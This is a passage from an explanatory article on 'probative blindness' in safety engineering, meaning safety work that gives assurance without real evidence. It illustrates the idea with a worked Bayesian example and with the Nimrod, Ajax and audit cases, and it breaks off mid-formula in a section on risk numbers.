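# Probative blindness: safety activities that give assurance without evidence

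## What is probative blindness, and where did the idea come from?

Probative blindness is a term from safety engineering, the discipline that tries to stop aircraft, railways, power stations and similar systems from harming people. It occurs when safety work makes people confident that a system is safe, even though they could have learned little or nothing from that work about whether it is. "Probative" comes from the law, where evidence has probative value if it helps to prove or disprove a disputed fact. Andrew (Drew) Rae, Rob Alexander and two colleagues at the University of York used the term in the title of a conference paper in October 2014, and Rae and Alexander developed the idea in a journal article in 2017.

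### The basic terms

Before a new fairground ride opens, its engineers meet to list the ways it could injure someone, estimate how quickly the restraints will wear, and run the ride with sandbags in the seats. Each of these is a safety activity, a task people do to manage safety. Each produces an artefact, a document or number, in this case a hazard list, a wear estimate and a test report. The owner, who attended none of these activities, reads the artefacts and comes to believe that the ride is safe. Engineers use "assurance" to mean both that confidence and the work of justifying it.

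Assurance is false when the available evidence does not justify it, even if the ride then runs for thirty years without hurting anybody. Whether results justify assurance depends on their probative value, which is how much they help to tell a safe ride from an unsafe one. The sandbag run has some probative value, because a ride with weak restraints would quite likely fail it. A signature confirming that the hazard meeting took place has almost none, because people can hold the meeting and sign for it even when the ride is dangerous.

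In many industries the owner must also write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments" that a system is safe enough to put into use in a particular setting. In Provan and Rae's podcast episode *Are safety cases an impending crisis?*, Rae explains that regulators have limited knowledge, resources and access, so after major accidents governments have made companies responsible for convincing the regulator that they are managing safety properly. The usual document, which can run to thousands of pages, describes the system, lists its hazards and the controls on each, and argues that the remaining risk is tolerable. A safety case could instead argue, for instance, that the previous system was safe and nothing important has changed since.

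*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. It dates their conceptual basis to the 1990s, when researchers at York and at the consultancy Adelard worked out how to set down a safety argument explicitly. Rae says in the podcast that the York group "pretty much invented the safety case in its modern form". Probative blindness is thus a criticism from inside the community that teaches and promotes this kind of work.

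Rae has since left York for Griffith University in Australia, where he is an associate professor. Bourne, in *Dr Drew Rae*, describes him as interested in the "myths, rituals and bad habits" around the work of managers and safety practitioners. Alexander is a senior lecturer in computer science at York and has published extensively on hazard analysis and testing autonomous systems.

### A question to a mailing list

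Eight months before the conference paper, Rae tested part of the idea on an email list for safety engineers. Martyn Thomas, who had contributed to a US National Academies report on dependable software, had started a discussion on 7 February 2014 with four questions. Which properties does a system need to be dependable enough for its use? What evidence would show that it has them? Is that evidence practical to obtain and, if not, what is the strongest related property that anyone can demonstrate? What should be done about the gap? Thomas observed that engineers usually deal with the gap by relying on the best practice described in a standard. Another member, Bertrand Ricque, replied that this looked circular, and added that most people who claim to comply with a standard have never read it.

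In the thread *Safety Cases*, Rae (2014) proposed asking Thomas's questions in the negative: if the system lacked the properties it needs, which activities or tests would be adequate to reveal the problem? Rae argued that trying to provide evidence that something is true works against a proper search for evidence that it is false. Since most evidence cannot fully establish that a system has a given property, Rae thought the best an engineer can do is choose evidence that would have had a good chance of revealing the property's absence.

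The change of wording makes a practical difference. If the fairground owner asks what shows that the restraints hold, the engineers can produce certificates, calculations, minutes and the supplier's assurances. If the owner asks what evidence would have looked different if the restraints were liable to spring open under load, the engineers may have only the sandbag test.

Rae then asked the list's members how often they had seen a safety analysis that met all of these conditions.

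- (a) Someone conducted it on a completed or nearly completed design.
- (b) It revealed that the design was not safe enough.
- (c) It led to a correction of the design that dealt with the problem.

A supplementary question was what the activity had been. Rae disclosed the motive so that nobody would suspect a trap. He had seen a lot of quantitative risk assessment, which estimates the probability and severity of accidents numerically, and much of it met condition (a). He had seen (b) and (c) follow only when somebody reviewed the analysis, not from carrying it out.

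This is one engineer's recollection, with no count of cases to support it. Earlier work may have removed the serious faults by the time a design is nearly finished, so an analysis that finds nothing may be correct. That explanation is weaker for the cases where a reviewer of the analysis found that the design was not safe enough, because the analysts had missed a fault that was already there. But many organisations would count the review as part of the assessment, and an assessment that includes a competent review might have fair probative value even if the calculation alone has little.

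Rae had already published doubts about risk numbers. In *The science and superstition of quantitative risk assessment* (2012), Rae, McDermid and Alexander pointed out that regulators often ask the public to accept estimates of a "risk" that nobody can directly perceive. They wrote that logical reasoning supports faith in these estimates but empirical evidence does not, and that the evidence that does exist about risk suggests people reason about it very unreliably. They published another paper on quantitative risk assessment in May 2014. The term "probative blindness" extended the criticism from this one technique to safety activities in general.

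### From "failing to update" to "false assurance"

Rae, John McDermid, Alexander and Mark Nicholson wrote the October 2014 conference paper, *Probative Blindness: How Safety Activity can Fail to Update Beliefs about Safety*. McDermid, a professor of software engineering at York, presented the idea in Manchester on 15 October in a keynote, *Probative blindness* (2014), at the Institution of Engineering and Technology's system safety conference. In a December discussion on the same mailing list, *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan* (2014), Peter Bishop of Adelard summarised the keynote as being about "people ignoring or not seeking contrary evidence" and suggested that it could well apply to the aircraft's batteries.

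Bishop's summary describes two faults that need different remedies. Some people do not seek contrary evidence, and choose activities that could not have produced any. Others ignore it, and may have run a good test and then explained away the bad result. In both cases, their belief about the system is the same as it would have been without the activity.

The journal article *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) opens by stating that "safety activities may provide assurance of safety even where such assurance is unwarranted," and names this phenomenon probative blindness.

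"Safety activities" limits the fault to things that people do for the sake of safety. An owner who is confident because the ride looks sturdy is overconfident, but no safety activity produced that confidence. "May provide" means that this can happen, without specifying how often. "Assurance of safety" is an effect on people, who start to believe that something is safe or become more comfortable believing it. "Unwarranted" means that the evidence doesn't justify the belief, though the belief may still be true. People can have unwarranted assurance about a safe ride, so the fault can exist for years without an accident to expose it. Rae and Alexander therefore look for it in both the hindsight analysis of accidents and the daily practice of safety work.

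The 2014 title describes a failure to update beliefs, and the 2017 title describes false assurance. The two descriptions are compatible because the first concerns the belief that the evidence supports, and the second concerns the belief that people hold. A result with no probative value gives a careful reasoner no grounds to raise or lower an estimate of safety. The people involved nevertheless have a new report in the file and a completed item in the plan, and they gain false assurance by treating the system as better supported than before. If they were already certain, their confidence may have no room to rise. The harm is then that no one notices the activity never offered a real chance to discover a problem.

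A companion article from the same year shows this gap in one common practice. Safety analysts often rely on experts to estimate how likely an event is, and they use special techniques to elicit and combine the estimates. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) note that using experts, gathering several opinions and applying these techniques all increase subjective confidence in the analysis. However, they report that expert estimates of risk are no more accurate than others, and that methods of combining them do not improve validity. An organisation that pays for a panel of experts instead of one would therefore gain confidence without getting better evidence.

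### Neighbouring faults

Rae and Alexander describe probative blindness partly by distinguishing it from other phenomena. Other safety researchers discuss two similar weaknesses that could be confused with it, but the definition distinguishes it from both.

Probative blindness differs from confirmation bias, which is people's tendency to seek evidence for a conclusion they have already reached and pay less attention to whatever contradicts it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this bias among the weaknesses of current practice, because a safety case often starts from the presumption that the system is safe enough. Probative blindness concerns the relation between an activity's results and the confidence that people draw from them. Confirmation bias can lead to it, most obviously when a team picks only activities that are bound to go well. But an unbiased engineer who follows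 a mandatory procedure exactly may also get a result that would be the same whether or not the system was safe, and keeping an open mind would not prevent this.

The same work criticises after-the-fact assurance, in which a company compiles its safety case after development, too late to influence the design. Rae's condition (a) concerns the same stage of a project. However, an activity's timing doesn't determine its probative value. A demanding test of a finished ride can have high probative value, though a failure at that point will be expensive to fix. A hazard meeting in the first week can have none. Habli and colleagues say it is a false premise that companies only ever produce safety cases at the end of development, but they treat the risk of confirmation bias as a credible objection.

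Probative blindness also differs from dishonesty. The 2017 definition does not require anyone to lie, and an assessor who knows that a report is worthless is not assured by it, though other readers may be. A mistaken approval is not always a case of probative blindness either. A good test sometimes passes a bad system, and the people who relied on it were unlucky but had reasonable grounds for their confidence.

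### A worked example

An invented example shows how to measure the difference. Its figures don't come from Rae and Alexander or any real ride. Suppose a manager believes from past experience, with probability 0.90, that a new ride is safe. The manager could use Review A, which checks that the paperwork is complete and in order, or Test B, which runs the ride at overload and then inspects the restraints.

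| | Review A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe rides that pass | 99% | 95% |
| Unsafe rides that pass | 97% | 20% |
| Belief that the ride is safe, before | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Belief after a pass | 0.902 | 0.977 |
| Belief after a failure | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The last two rows follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(safe | pass) = P(safe) × P(pass | safe) ÷ [P(safe) × P(pass | safe) + P(unsafe) × P(pass | unsafe)]

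Counting rides gives the same answer. Of 1,000 new rides, 900 are safe and 100 are not. Under review A, 891 safe rides and 97 unsafe ones pass, so the share of passing rides that are safe is 891 out of 988, or about 0.902, barely above the manager's starting figure of 0.9. Under test B, 855 safe rides and only 20 unsafe ones pass, so the share is 855 out of 875, or about 0.977. A ride that fails test B is more likely unsafe than safe, because 80 unsafe rides fail and only 45 safe ones do.

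The ratio of the two pass rates determines how far a pass should move belief. For test B it is 95 to 20, or 4.75. For review A it is 99 to 97, or about 1.02, and a ratio of exactly 1 would leave belief unchanged. Review A has some value, since a failure lowers belief to 0.75, but it fails only 12 rides in 1,000, including just 3 of the 100 dangerous ones.

If the manager treats a pass from review A like a pass from test B, as grounds for a 0.977 probability that a ride is safe, the manager will expect about 23 in every 1,000 approved rides to be dangerous. The true figure is 98. This is false assurance, and it arises even though review A involved no procedural error. A longer report would not help, because length does not change the ratio. More reviews would help very slowly, since about 76 passes from independent reviews of this quality would equal one pass from test B, and reviews based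 on the same paperwork are not independent.

Test B can also lose its value if the owner may repeat it up to ten times on an unchanged ride and report only the pass. If the attempts are independent, about 89% of unsafe rides will eventually pass, and the reported pass supports a belief of only about 0.91 that the ride is safe. The certificate for passing test B looks the same whether the owner ran the test once or repeated it until the ride passed. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes a related point about statistical testing of the kind used in some nuclear applications, where assessors should ask whether an unreliable system could also have earned the entry "Passed N tests".

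The manager in the example can look up how often unsafe rides pass, but engineers on real projects usually have no such figure. Habli and colleagues remark that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they are effective at all, since this is very hard to measure. Rae's question to the mailing list was a rough substitute for the missing figure, because an engineer who doesn't know how often an activity would miss a fault can at least try to recall whether it has ever found one.

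### What low probative value does not imply

Rae limited the argument from the start. He told the list in 2014 that not all safety activities are about evidence, and that most are about getting the design right so that there are no safety problems to reveal. Tracy White, another member, objected that nobody could claim to have got the design right without evidence, and that whatever engineers had done to get it right would supply that evidence.

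Rae answered that "done" and "claimed" are different things. Many activities that help make a design safe are only indirect evidence that it is safe. They show that the engineers tried hard, which is weaker than showing that they succeeded. Safety engineers distinguish process evidence, about how people did the work, from product evidence, about the system itself. On the fairground ride, a decision to fit restraints that stay locked when the power fails may prevent more injuries than any test, but the minutes recording that decision are weak evidence that the locks work. The criticism applies to using the minutes as proof, so it is no reason for the owner to stop holding design meetings.

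Rae also described the opposite case: activities that engineers use heavily to generate evidence but that make a design safer only indirectly. He put a lot of quantitative analysis in this group. It improves safety directly only if it reveals issues that people then address by changing the design or its operation. Otherwise, in his words, "it is evidence without improvement". Rae still saw value in making explicit arguments for safety. He told White that one advantage of a safety case is that it forces its writers to consider exactly what their evidence does and does not show.

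## Which accidents show it?

Probative blindness is only one of the ways safety work fails, so not every accident that follows safety work is an instance of it. Rae and Alexander identify historical instances in their 2017 article and discuss the characteristics and causes of those instances. To decide whether a given accident is one, an investigator has to examine the safety paperwork as closely as the wreckage to learn what the safety work could have found.

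### Three ways to miss a danger

Suppose a restraint springs open in the fairground ride's first week and injures someone. The safety work could have failed in three ways, each with a different remedy.

| What went wrong | On the fairground ride | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The activity could not find the problem | An inspector checked only that the file was complete | A different activity |
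| The activity found the problem and people ignored it | The restraint opened during the sandbag run, and the owner let the public on anyway | Someone with the power to keep the ride closed |
| Nobody did the activity properly | The engineers put sandbags in half the seats and went home early | The same activity, done properly |

Only the inspector's check is clearly a case of probative blindness. The sandbag run that the owner ignored had plenty of probative value. The half-finished run is harder to classify. If the owner trusts it, that confidence is unwarranted, which fits the wording of the 2017 definition. But the method was sound, and an organisation that replaced the method would be fixing the wrong thing. To classify a case, it helps to ask whether competent people, doing the activity as intended, would have got different results for a dangerous system and a safe one.

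### The Nimrod safety case

RAF Nimrod XV230, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand, Afghanistan, on 2 September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider background. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), covered both the aircraft and its safety case.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) attributed the fire to fuel that leaked onto an exposed 400-degree pipe. The fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft's original design and later modifications had created this risk decades earlier. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, said that the cause of the fire "will never finally be determined", according to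 Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. But in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), the company accepted full responsibility for failing to apply its own procedures properly, and apologised.

The safety case was meant to uncover hidden hazards in an aircraft type the RAF had already flown for decades. BAE Systems drew it up with the MOD's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts the cost at £400,000 and dates the work to 2001–2005. The work produced a large amount of paperwork whose conclusion, in Haddon-Cave's summary, was that the aircraft was safe.

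The analysts had listed the hazard that Haddon-Cave considers fatal, but they never assessed it properly. It was H73, a catastrophic fire involving the hot pipe and a connected air duct. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reprints part of the Review's summary, records that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73 had both labels, so the two groups overlap and the percentages cannot be added.

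At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the task properly and that they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave says the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

The main fault in the hazard analysis was that nobody did it properly. Fuel lines close to very hot pipes are an obvious danger, and a competent team that followed H73 to its conclusion would have had to ask what would put out a fire there. Haddon-Cave calls the safety case the best opportunity to identify the fatal risk, which makes sense only if the method could have worked. The Review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *The Nimrod Review*).

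The approval is closer to probative blindness. A presentation that lists each phase as complete can look the same whether the analysts have closed every hazard or left four in ten open. An approver would have seen the difference by counting the open hazards in the hazard list. The case is mixed because BAE Systems' account was misleading, and the audience would have learned more from a frank one. But an approval that relies on the supplier's description of its own work is weakest when the supplier has something to hide, which is when the customer most needs it.

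Tim Kelly, a safety case specialist at York, had described a similar problem in 2008, in an article that Haddon-Cave recommends. Engineers often draw a safety argument as a diagram of linked claims. Kelly warned about diagrams in which one box contains the claim that the engineers have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards, with a reference to a hazard log that shows exceptions. Someone who reads only the diagram won't see those exceptions.

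#### What the documents could not contain

Even careful work on the Nimrod documents might have missed part of the danger. Haddon-Cave lists as a general shortcoming of military safety cases that they assess old aircraft "as designed", which leaves out deterioration and maintenance problems. Drawings that show a fuel coupling near a hot duct can't show how often the couplings on a particular ageing aircraft leak. The people most likely to know were the crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, but they took no part in the safety case, and very few knew that it existed. To the extent that the analysts relied on old design papers, their work could not have revealed the effects of age, however careful they were.

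People also ignored evidence that did not come from any safety activity. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not alarmed anyone. Haddon-Cave describes this as "the normalization of deviance", meaning that people get used to a warning sign because nothing terrible has followed it yet. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The Review, as quoted by Aerossurance, said this should have been a "wake up call".

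These failures all involved a prior assumption that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave complains that military safety cases were written to argue that an aircraft was safe, instead of to examine why its hazards might make it unsafe. Someone who already believes the aircraft is safe will treat a hazard marked "Open" as unfinished paperwork, while someone who is unsure will see it as a possible reason to stop flying.

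The false assurance probably affected the officials and advisers who received the safety case, who were also the people best placed to demand changes. It can't have affected the many people at Kinloss who had never heard of the safety case. Haddon-Cave says that safety cases of this kind "lulled people into a sense of false security". If the officials were already confident, though, they mainly lost the chance to discover that they were wrong.

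The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses Nimrod to criticize where safety effort goes. It describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments for safety and little time making the system safe. This differs from probative blindness, which requires somebody to believe the paperwork. The criticism would still hold if everyone involved knew that the paperwork proved nothing.

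Haddon-Cave's Review recommended that the MOD keep safety cases but write them in-house, give front-line operators and maintainers a major role, and rename them "Risk Cases", because they should be about managing risk rather than assuming safety. Haddon-Cave says that the Review shared concerns raised by Kelly and by John McDermid, who later co-wrote the first paper on probative blindness. The two had advised that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and point out where they are not. The new name did not last. Feakins and colleagues report that the MOD was among the authorities that reviewed and rejected risk cases.

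### Audits and batteries

Several of these criticisms had come up a few years earlier in Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, told the inquiry that safety auditors "tended to chase paper trails" when they should have been checking what was happening in practice. He thought a lack of skill might partly explain this, but he also suggested that auditors believed their job was only to check compliance with the accepted safety case. He said people seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

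An audit of that kind cannot find a hazard that the safety case omits. If a railway's safety case leaves out a dangerous signal, an auditor, however skilled, can confirm that staff do everything the document requires and still learn nothing about the signal. Holden's testimony, as Haddon-Cave quotes it, was about railway audits in general, so it shows a weakness in the system of auditing but does not show that a particular audit led to the collision.

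The battery fire on a Boeing 787 at Boston airport is harder to classify. Bishop connected it with probative blindness in a 2014 email discussion among engineers about whether Boeing could have checked an assumption about the batteries. Peter Ladkin, an academic who specialises in accident analysis, pointed out that standard handbooks covered thermal runaway in lithium batteries, in which a cell's heat drives reactions that produce still more heat. If that knowledge was readily available, the fault looks like ignoring evidence. Matthew Squair, another engineer on the list, argued that the 787 team and the US aviation regulator had misunderstood "the value and limitations of testing" in this case. That comes closer to probative blindness, because a team that overrates a test will take too much comfort from a pass. These were opinions exchanged by email, and they are not enough to establish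 which fault mattered more.

### The Ajax armoured vehicle

Ajax is a tracked armoured vehicle that General Dynamics builds for the British Army. Its noise and vibration have repeatedly made soldiers ill, and the safety work on it has all three faults.

The clearest match with probative blindness is the "noise and vibration calculator" that General Dynamics used in a 2020–21 review to set safe operating limits for the vehicles at different speeds and on different terrains. According to a speaker in a parliamentary debate on 14 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the calculator estimated how long a soldier could safely be exposed to noise and vibration but did not measure either. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the MOD's own research body, raised concerns about this.

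The company's list of causes included the tracks and suspension, the engine mounting and the crew's headsets, but also poor bolting, cable routing and welding. Faults of workmanship can vary from one vehicle to the next, so an estimate could miss them. If the calculator worked from speed and terrain, it would have given the same safe exposure time for a well-built Ajax and one with loose bolts, and only an instrument inside the vehicle would have detected the difference.

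At least one expert body, Dstl, had noticed a similar weakness in the evidence earlier. Janes, the defence publisher, wrote that the first reports of trouble reached the MOD in December 2018, and that Dstl then advised that nobody had independently assured the vehicle's safety, because the assurance used General Dynamics' own calculations. The procurement minister, Jeremy Quin, later said that noise levels were above the legal limit and that the MOD had repeatedly failed to act on concerns from expert advisers and soldiers. The MOD's review also found that the Army had tacitly expected soldiers to put up with such conditions. In all of this, people ignored what others had told them, and better measurement would not have fixed that.

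The MOD published its safety report in December 2021. RUSI, a London defence think tank, called the report thorough but wrote that the precise engineering cause was still "an Ajax mystery". The National Audit Office, which scrutinises government spending, reported on the programme in 2022, and the barrister Clive Sheldon reported on it in 2023.

In early November 2025, the MOD declared that Ajax had reached Initial Operating Capability, the milestone at which a first group of vehicles is ready for service. Within days, the Army suspended Ajax operations because soldiers had reported health problems during an exercise called Titan Storm, according to Shephard Media's *UK MoD clears British Army's Ajax*. The British Armed Forces Federation's *Ajax* reports that 33 soldiers had symptoms, five of whom were still under medical review in March 2026.

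The MOD then cleared the vehicle again as safe "when maintained and operated as designed". Lieutenant General Anna-Lee Reilly of the MOD's procurement arm told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in March 2026 that, according to the Army's investigation, crews had not kept to the specification during the month-long exercise. The explanation is technically plausible, since a track that is too loose makes excessive noise, according to Forces News. General Dynamics pointed to more than 42,000 kilometres of instrumented trials, which answers the earlier objection that nobody had measured anything.

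The committee doubted whether the operating limits were realistic, since the MOD expected crews to carry out checks every time the vehicle stopped. Army Technology reports that the manufacturer's assurances appear to contradict the MOD on how often crews must make these checks. If the MOD is right, the vehicle was safe within its limits and the crews did not do their part properly. If the committee is right, the trials may have been good evidence about a well-adjusted vehicle but poor evidence about one that tired soldiers drive for a month. More kilometres with perfectly adjusted tracks would not have exposed that problem. The MOD's wording also lets officials blame any new illness on misuse, and never count it against the vehicle, unless somebody decides beforehand what counts as proper operation and records whether crews achieve it.

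*When complicated governance meets complex reality* (2026), an article in *Safety Science*, has its own explanation. It argues that organisations design their safety governance for complicated systems, which have many parts but behave predictably, and then apply it to complex ones, where dangerous behaviour emerges from how the parts interact. In the Ajax programme it traces four "epistemic pathologies", or faults in how an organisation comes to know things:

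- assurance that has lost touch with its context
- the suppression of feedback, along with the same growing tolerance of warning signs that Haddon-Cave saw in the Nimrod fleet
- "narrative capture", which the article connects with the "ecology of action", the philosopher Edgar Morin's term for the way actions escape the intentions of those who take them
- disagreement over what counts as true, in which the organisation gives little weight to what people know from experience

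The first of these, which the article calls "decontextualised assurance", is the closest to probative blindness. Evidence separated from the conditions of use can be accurate and still fail to show whether a vehicle is safe for its crew. Suppressed feedback belongs with ignored evidence. The marginalisation of experience also belongs there if people asked the soldiers and dismissed their answers, but it is closer to probative blindness if the assessment was designed in a way that left their answers out. Narrative capture has no close counterpart in the 2017 definition, which concerns the link between an activity and a belief, not how an official story gathers momentum. The article cites *The Nimrod Review* and Rae's 2014 work on quantitative risk assessment, but bases its framework on an "evidence ecology" that links governance, assurance and programme management.

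*When complicated governance meets complex reality* says the November 2025 recurrence demonstrates that successive reviews and resets had not reformed how the programme handled evidence. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a single recurrence whose cause the MOD and MPs still dispute, and the instrumented trials suggest that at least the measuring had improved. But the timing counts heavily against the MOD. Within days of it declaring the vehicle ready, soldiers on an ordinary exercise had found a problem that the MOD's assurance process had either missed or assumed crews would prevent.

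## Why does it happen, and how common is it?

Accident cases cannot show how common probative blindness is, because researchers choose them by their outcome. In the fairground example, the overload test (test B) stops 80 of 100 dangerous rides, while the paperwork check (review A) stops only 3. If rides that fail never open, every ride that injures someone has a pass certificate, whichever check its owner used. An investigator who works backwards from the injuries sees none of the 80 rides that test B stopped, so cannot tell the good test from the nearly worthless review.

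Rae and Alexander have since co-written a paper that raises a similar objection. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan, Aboelssaad and Alexander, 2020) calls accidents "the most interesting and least useful objects of investigation". Researchers almost always learn about an accident second-hand, from data that investigators have already filtered and interpreted. Accidents are also so rare and complex that each one fits too many explanations to test any of them. To find out what was unusual about the work before an accident, researchers must also compare it with work on ordinary days. The manifesto recommends using accidents only for "very preliminary theory building" and studying everyday work instead.

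In their 2017 article, Rae and Alexander discuss characteristics and causes associated with historical instances of probative blindness. This part of the article is weaker because a feature that precedes every accident in a set, such as a tight deadline, may be just as common in organisations that never have an accident. Causes identified in this way are hypotheses, and the same cases cannot show that probative blindness makes accidents more likely.

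The claim that the phenomenon exists holds up much better. Anyone can, without counting accidents, examine how an activity works and ask whether a dangerous system would have changed its result. An exposure estimate made without measurements from the vehicle, as with Ajax, cannot reveal a loose bolt, whether or not any soldier falls ill. Rae and Alexander also meant their historical examples as a starting point for investigating the probative value of current activities. But they claimed that the phenomenon was evident in daily practice too, and only studies of ordinary work can support that.

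### Why organisations keep doing it

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, offer an explanation that does not depend on accidents. They distinguish safety work, which people do mainly to manage safety, from the safety of work, which is the prevention of injury. In their view, safety work is more a performance than a way of reaching a goal. Some of it may prevent injuries, but that is only part of its purpose.

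The model has four kinds of safety work. *Smoke screen safety*, a blog post hostile to the model, lists them with short definitions. The fairground examples are invented.

| Kind of safety work | Purpose | On the fairground ride |
|---|---|---|
| Social | To affirm that people value safety and have achieved it | The manager opens each staff meeting with a story about safety |
| Demonstrated | To prove safety to outsiders | The owner prepares a file for the inspector |
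| Administrative | To set and follow rules | A clerk checks that someone has signed every daily form |
| Physical | To change the workplace | An engineer fits a stronger restraint |

Only the stronger restraint makes the ride safer directly. The other activities work through a chain of effects, any of which can fail. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) used the example of a safety induction. It has to change what new workers know or think about, which has to change how they act on site, which has to make the work safer. Rae said there was "very, very little specific evidence" linking safety work to the safety of work, though he was sure that some safety work made a big difference.

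Organisations have good reasons to continue these activities even when the chain is broken. The safety of work is extremely hard to measure, so organisations use evidence of safety work instead. Without that evidence, an organisation could not convince its stakeholders that it was doing enough, and could not carry on its main business. The fairground owner, however good the restraints are, cannot open without a file that the inspector accepts, so the file is worth its cost whether or not it has any probative value.

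Inspectors have little choice but to ask for documents. Rae gave the example of roadside crews who maintain water systems. Even people from their own company have to phone the supervisor to find the crews, who work differently when someone is watching. The demand for documents can also be circular. Rae said in Provan and Rae's podcast that companies need risk assessments because the regulator insists on them, and the regulator insists because safety people said this was how to do safety.

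Experience does not correct the habit either. If serious accidents are rare, an organisation that does useless safety work will usually have a clean record, and its managers can easily credit the work for it. Provan told the inspectors that managers see fewer people getting hurt and conclude that they should keep doing all of it.

A safety activity can be a performance without being a case of probative blindness. Many companies begin meetings with a "safety moment", a brief talk about safety. Rae said he had never met anyone who seriously believed that this made people safer. If so, it gives no false assurance. Rae thought it was useful because it lets people show that they care about safety before a meeting in which they will have to compromise it. The risk of false assurance is probably greatest in demonstrated safety, because the people who read the file don't know how much of it is for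 show.

### Studies of ordinary work

Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) spent time among safety professionals to study their daily work for *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*. They found that the professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social work, and that their organisations made physical safety work difficult for them. The professionals often could not state an objective for a task. Someone who can't say what a task is for will struggle to say what result would count as bad news, so probative blindness could easily arise in this setting. But the finding is about the people who do safety work, and to establish false assurance, a researcher would also have to find out what managers and regulators came to believe because of that work.

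Engineering has had less of this kind of study. Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding safety engineering practice*, complain that organisations have spent decades introducing fixes without first finding out what was wrong. Two of the four authors, Alexander and Mark Nicholson, had co-written the first paper on probative blindness. They propose comparing safety practice in three forms:

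- as desired, meaning the objectives that the people responsible for a project have for safety
- as required, meaning the procedures and standards that are supposed to achieve those objectives
- as observed, meaning what engineers actually do

Suppose the fairground owner wants restraints that never open under load. The procedure requires an hour's run with sandbags, but the engineers stop after twenty minutes. A checklist might get them to finish the hour. But if the restraints fail only when wet, and the procedure specifies a dry day, even the full hour will not reveal the fault. Osborne and colleagues point out that a checklist cannot help when the procedure itself is wrong. Probative blindness lies mostly in this gap between what people want and what the procedure can deliver, which even perfect compliance cannot close.

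Osborne and colleagues find reason to worry about that gap in BS EN 61508, a general standard for safety functions. A company complies by meeting objectives, which it does by satisfying requirements, and it can satisfy those by using recommended techniques. They say the standard's committee based all of this on expert judgement rather than data, and that nobody knows whether following the standard leads directly to a safe design or whether a safe design comes from engineers who cared enough to produce one. Their paper mainly presents a method for looking for the problem, with one worked example from military software. They describe the existing evidence of poor practice as anecdotal and do not estimate how common the problem is.

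The most direct evidence about assurance comes from audits. *Audit masquerade*, by the safety practitioner Ben Hutchinson and the researchers Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae, examined whether audits find serious problems. Bateman, on the forum of the New Zealand magazine *Safeguard*, summarised Hutchinson's finding that health and safety audits did not effectively detect the weak signals that warn of disaster and served more as a source of comfort.

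Practitioners who replied to Bateman disagreed about what this meant. Craig Carlyle said that some older audits had been box-ticking exercises that gave a false sense of security. Aaron Marshall objected that audits are for assurance, not for identifying hazards, and that the people who know a process best should look for weak signals. His objection is a fair defence of auditors, who may have been asked only to check compliance, but it does little to justify the comfort that managers take from their reports. Graham Neate blamed individual auditors, saying that a competent one should look past the paperwork.

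Hutchinson's interviews with auditors suggest that competence would not be enough to prevent probative blindness. In *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety*, an episode of Kell's podcast, Hutchinson says auditors spoke at length about sites that put on a show for the day of the audit. They sometimes had to accept evidence that technically met their request, although they knew something was not quite right. An audit of such a site may give the same result whether the site is careful or careless on other days.

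Hutchinson also describes the ventilation plan at Pike River, a New Zealand coal mine where an explosion killed many people. The plan appeared to follow the best international standards and could reassure a manager who was worried about gas, but it could not work as intended in practice. The sociologist Lee Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents". Hutchinson adds that the conditions found before disasters are present every day for years beforehand and remain afterwards. If that is right, false assurance may be very common, and finding these conditions at a site is of little use in judging whether the site is close to disaster.

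Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, analysed what investigators mean when they blame an accident partly on poor auditing. They note that there has been comparatively little research on how well audits perform. Their material can clarify what people expect of an audit, but it has the same selection problem as the accident cases, because investigators have no reason to criticise a bad audit at a site where no accident happened.

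Gelderen and colleagues (2017) found that hospital boards regarded their internal audits as effective for governing patient safety. This is weak evidence that the audits work, since a board with false assurance would say the same. The study also found that auditors could pick up "soft signals", such as an unsafe culture or poor communication, during interviews and site visits, but that these signals were absent from the written reports. The audits therefore had some probative value, but part of it was lost before the results reached the board.

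### Risk numbers as a test case

Quantitative risk assessment ought to be easy to check, because it produces a number that could turn out to be wrong. In practice the number is often too small for experience to contradict it. Suppose analysts estimate that a ride will have one fatal accident in 10,000 years, when the true rate is one in 1,000. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of a clean record is

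P(no accident) = e^(−rate × years)

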